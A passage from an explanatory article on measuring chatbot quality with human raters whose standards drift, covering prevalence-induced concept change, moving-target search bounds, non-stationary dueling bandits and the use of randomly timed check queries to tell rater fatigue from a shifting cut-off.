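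The direction of the shift depends on feedback. Telling people after every image whether they were right made them even more reluctant. In simple sorting tasks without feedback, people often widen the category instead. As blue dots become rare, for example, they start to call purplish dots blue. Psychologists call this *prevalence-induced concept change*. Caruso and colleagues report that Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) produced this widening when they withheld feedback and the usual reluctance when they gave it. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports the same widening in judgments of which symptoms count as an illness, although the effects were small.

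This matters to a company that improves its chatbot while the same people review it. As severe responses become rare, reviewers without feedback may begin to reject milder ones, and the company would then underestimate its progress. Starting a new batch may not reset the reviewers' standard. In a large online experiment reported in *How one block of trials influences the next*, the share of diseased cases in one block of skin images affected people's decisions in later blocks.

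Raters may change their opinion after seeing earlier items, especially about the boundary between two neighbouring categories. The usual precaution is to show items in random order, as *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) recommends. An adaptive search can't fully follow this advice because it chooses the order itself, and after the first few queries it shows the rater almost only borderline items.

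The queries also reveal what the company believes. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *Privacy-Resolution Tradeoff for Adaptive Noisy Twenty Questions Estimation*, give the example of a search for the number 3 among 16. Somebody who sees the questions but not the answers can work out that the number is 3 or 4. A rater sees the questions too. After a dozen queries about responses near 513, the rater may infer that the line belongs near there and adjust to it, a form of anchoring. If an early mistake had led the search there, the rater's later answers would then support the mistake. It is uncertain whether raters do this, but *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* raises the general concern that observers may adapt to the items an adaptive procedure selects. The queries would then change the quantity they are meant to measure, and their order could bias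 the result.

### Searching for a moving target

Some theorems allow the target to move, but only in restricted ways. Zhou and Hero (2022), in *Resolution Limits of Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Search for a Moving Target*, assume that the target travels at a constant but unknown velocity during each of B periods. The questioner knows when each period ends and an upper limit on the speed. For the main results, this limit must approach zero as the number of queries grows. The questioner fixes all the queries in advance, and each answer concerns the target's position when the question is asked.

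With a single period, the questioner has to learn two numbers, the starting point and the velocity, so accuracy improves half as fast per query as it would for a stationary target. For the company to track a steadily drifting cut-off to within one part in 1,024, the leading term at p = 0.1 rises from 19 queries to 38. Each further period adds another unknown velocity, so four periods take about 94 queries in total if the company divides them well.

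Zhou and Hero also prove that starting a fresh search in every period wastes queries, however many are available. The target starts each period where it ended the last one, so the questioner already knows roughly where it is. By their formula, the company would need about 188 queries with fresh searches, instead of 94. This is a good argument against discarding everything when an alarm goes off, at least if standards move gradually. After a jump to an unrelated cut-off, the old estimate would be little use.

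Zhou and Hero's assumptions fit people poorly. They assume that the change times are known, but nobody tells the company when a rater's standard starts to move. They call this a strong assumption, although it makes their results a benchmark for harder cases. A rater also could not answer their queries, which are about sets made of many separate intervals.

### Comparisons when preferences change

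Researchers study changing preferences between items as a *dueling bandit* problem. In each of T rounds, the learner shows the person two of K items and records which one they prefer. The aim is to keep showing good items while learning, so the loss in each round depends on how much more than half the time the person's current favourite would beat the items shown.

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gives the best possible rates under two limits on change. If the preferences switch S times, the average loss per round is on the order of √(SK/T). With ten responses (K), 10,000 comparisons (T) and four switches, that is about 0.06, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the preferences change gradually by a total amount V, the average loss is on the order of (VK/T)^(1/3). Reducing V to an eighth then halves the loss,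 as in the example with the window.

*ANACONDA* (2022) points out that without some limit on the total change, no learner can make its average loss shrink towards zero in the worst case. Saha and Gupta's algorithm also must be given S or V in advance. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) examines whether a learner can do without this information and still have a loss bound in which the only changes that count are *significant shifts*, those that leave no item safe to keep showing.

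In general it can't. Suppose a rater compares short, medium and long answers to a question. On some days the rater always prefers the short answer to the long one, and on other days always the reverse. The medium answer is almost level with both. If the days alternate at random, either answer in a comparison is equally likely to win, exactly as it would be for a rater with no preferences. The medium answer is safe throughout, so there are no significant shifts, but the learner can't discover which answer is safe. Suk and Agarwal prove that any algorithm can lose at least 1/8 per round on average in such cases, however long it runs.

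Their own algorithm succeeds under two conditions. Define one answer's lead over another as the probability that the rater prefers it, minus one half. When the rater prefers A to B and B to C, A's lead over C must be at least as large as each of the other two leads and no larger than their sum. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. The alternating rater is no easier to learn under these conditions, which rule out a medium answer that is almost level with two extremes so far apart. No answer would then be safe, and the rater would count as shifting again and again, a case in which the theorem guarantees little.

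### Telling drift from harder questions

In an adaptive search, late queries are harder than early ones because they fall closer to the cut-off. Accuracy therefore falls during the session and answers probably get slower, as they would if the rater were tired. The company can't tell from its logs whether the cause is difficulty or fatigue.

When a batch is in random order, every part of the session has about the same mix of items, so a change in the answers points to a change in the rater. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) applied this reasoning to two annotators who labelled passages from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. One annotator's share of "annoying" labels was steady within each of two batches but rose from 5.6% in the first to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Hidden repeats of 80 items did not reveal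 this rise, since that annotator changed two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which could easily be chance.

A company that wants to keep its adaptive search can add a few *check queries*. It picks several responses in advance and asks about them at random times, regardless of the posterior. The table shows how often the gradual rater would reject four such responses after different changes. The tired rater answers 30% of queries at random, the practised one has a curve twice as steep, and the stricter one has a cut-off of 280.

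| Rater | Response 200 | Response 300 | Response 320 | Response 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 50% | 73% | 99% |
| Tired | 15% | 50% | 66% | 85% |
| Practised | 0% | 50% | 88% | 100% |
| Stricter | 2% | 73% | 88% | 100% |

The company can use easy checks to detect fatigue and borderline checks to detect a change in the rater's standard. It needs several checks because response 320 alone would not show whether the rater had improved with practice or become stricter. The checks have to come at random times because those always placed at the end of a batch would test the rater only when they were most tired.

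Large changes take few checks to detect. If the cut-off moves by 60 places, about a dozen checks of response 300 in each half of the session will usually reveal it. Detecting a move of 20 places takes about 66 checks in each half, more than the whole search would need by the benchmark at p = 0.3. The company could pool checks from many raters if it expects them all to drift in the same direction, for instance after a change in the guidelines. Since raters may remember their earlier answers, responses of equal severity can be better checks than exact repeats.

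Check queries also help a company that decides whom to ask based on recent performance. Mou and colleagues train a network that hands each case to either a person or a model, depending partly on whether the person's latest answers were right. In tests with simulated people whose accuracy drifted, this network outperformed methods that ignore time. But the system can measure the person's accuracy only on the cases it hands them, and between those it keeps the last result. If it stops consulting a tired person, it can't detect their recovery unless it occasionally sends them a case.

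The company needs a comparison group to find out whether the queries themselves changed the raters' standard. It can randomly assign raters to either the adaptive search or a batch of queries in random order, and give both groups the same checks. If only the raters in the adaptive search become stricter, the choice of queries is the likely cause.
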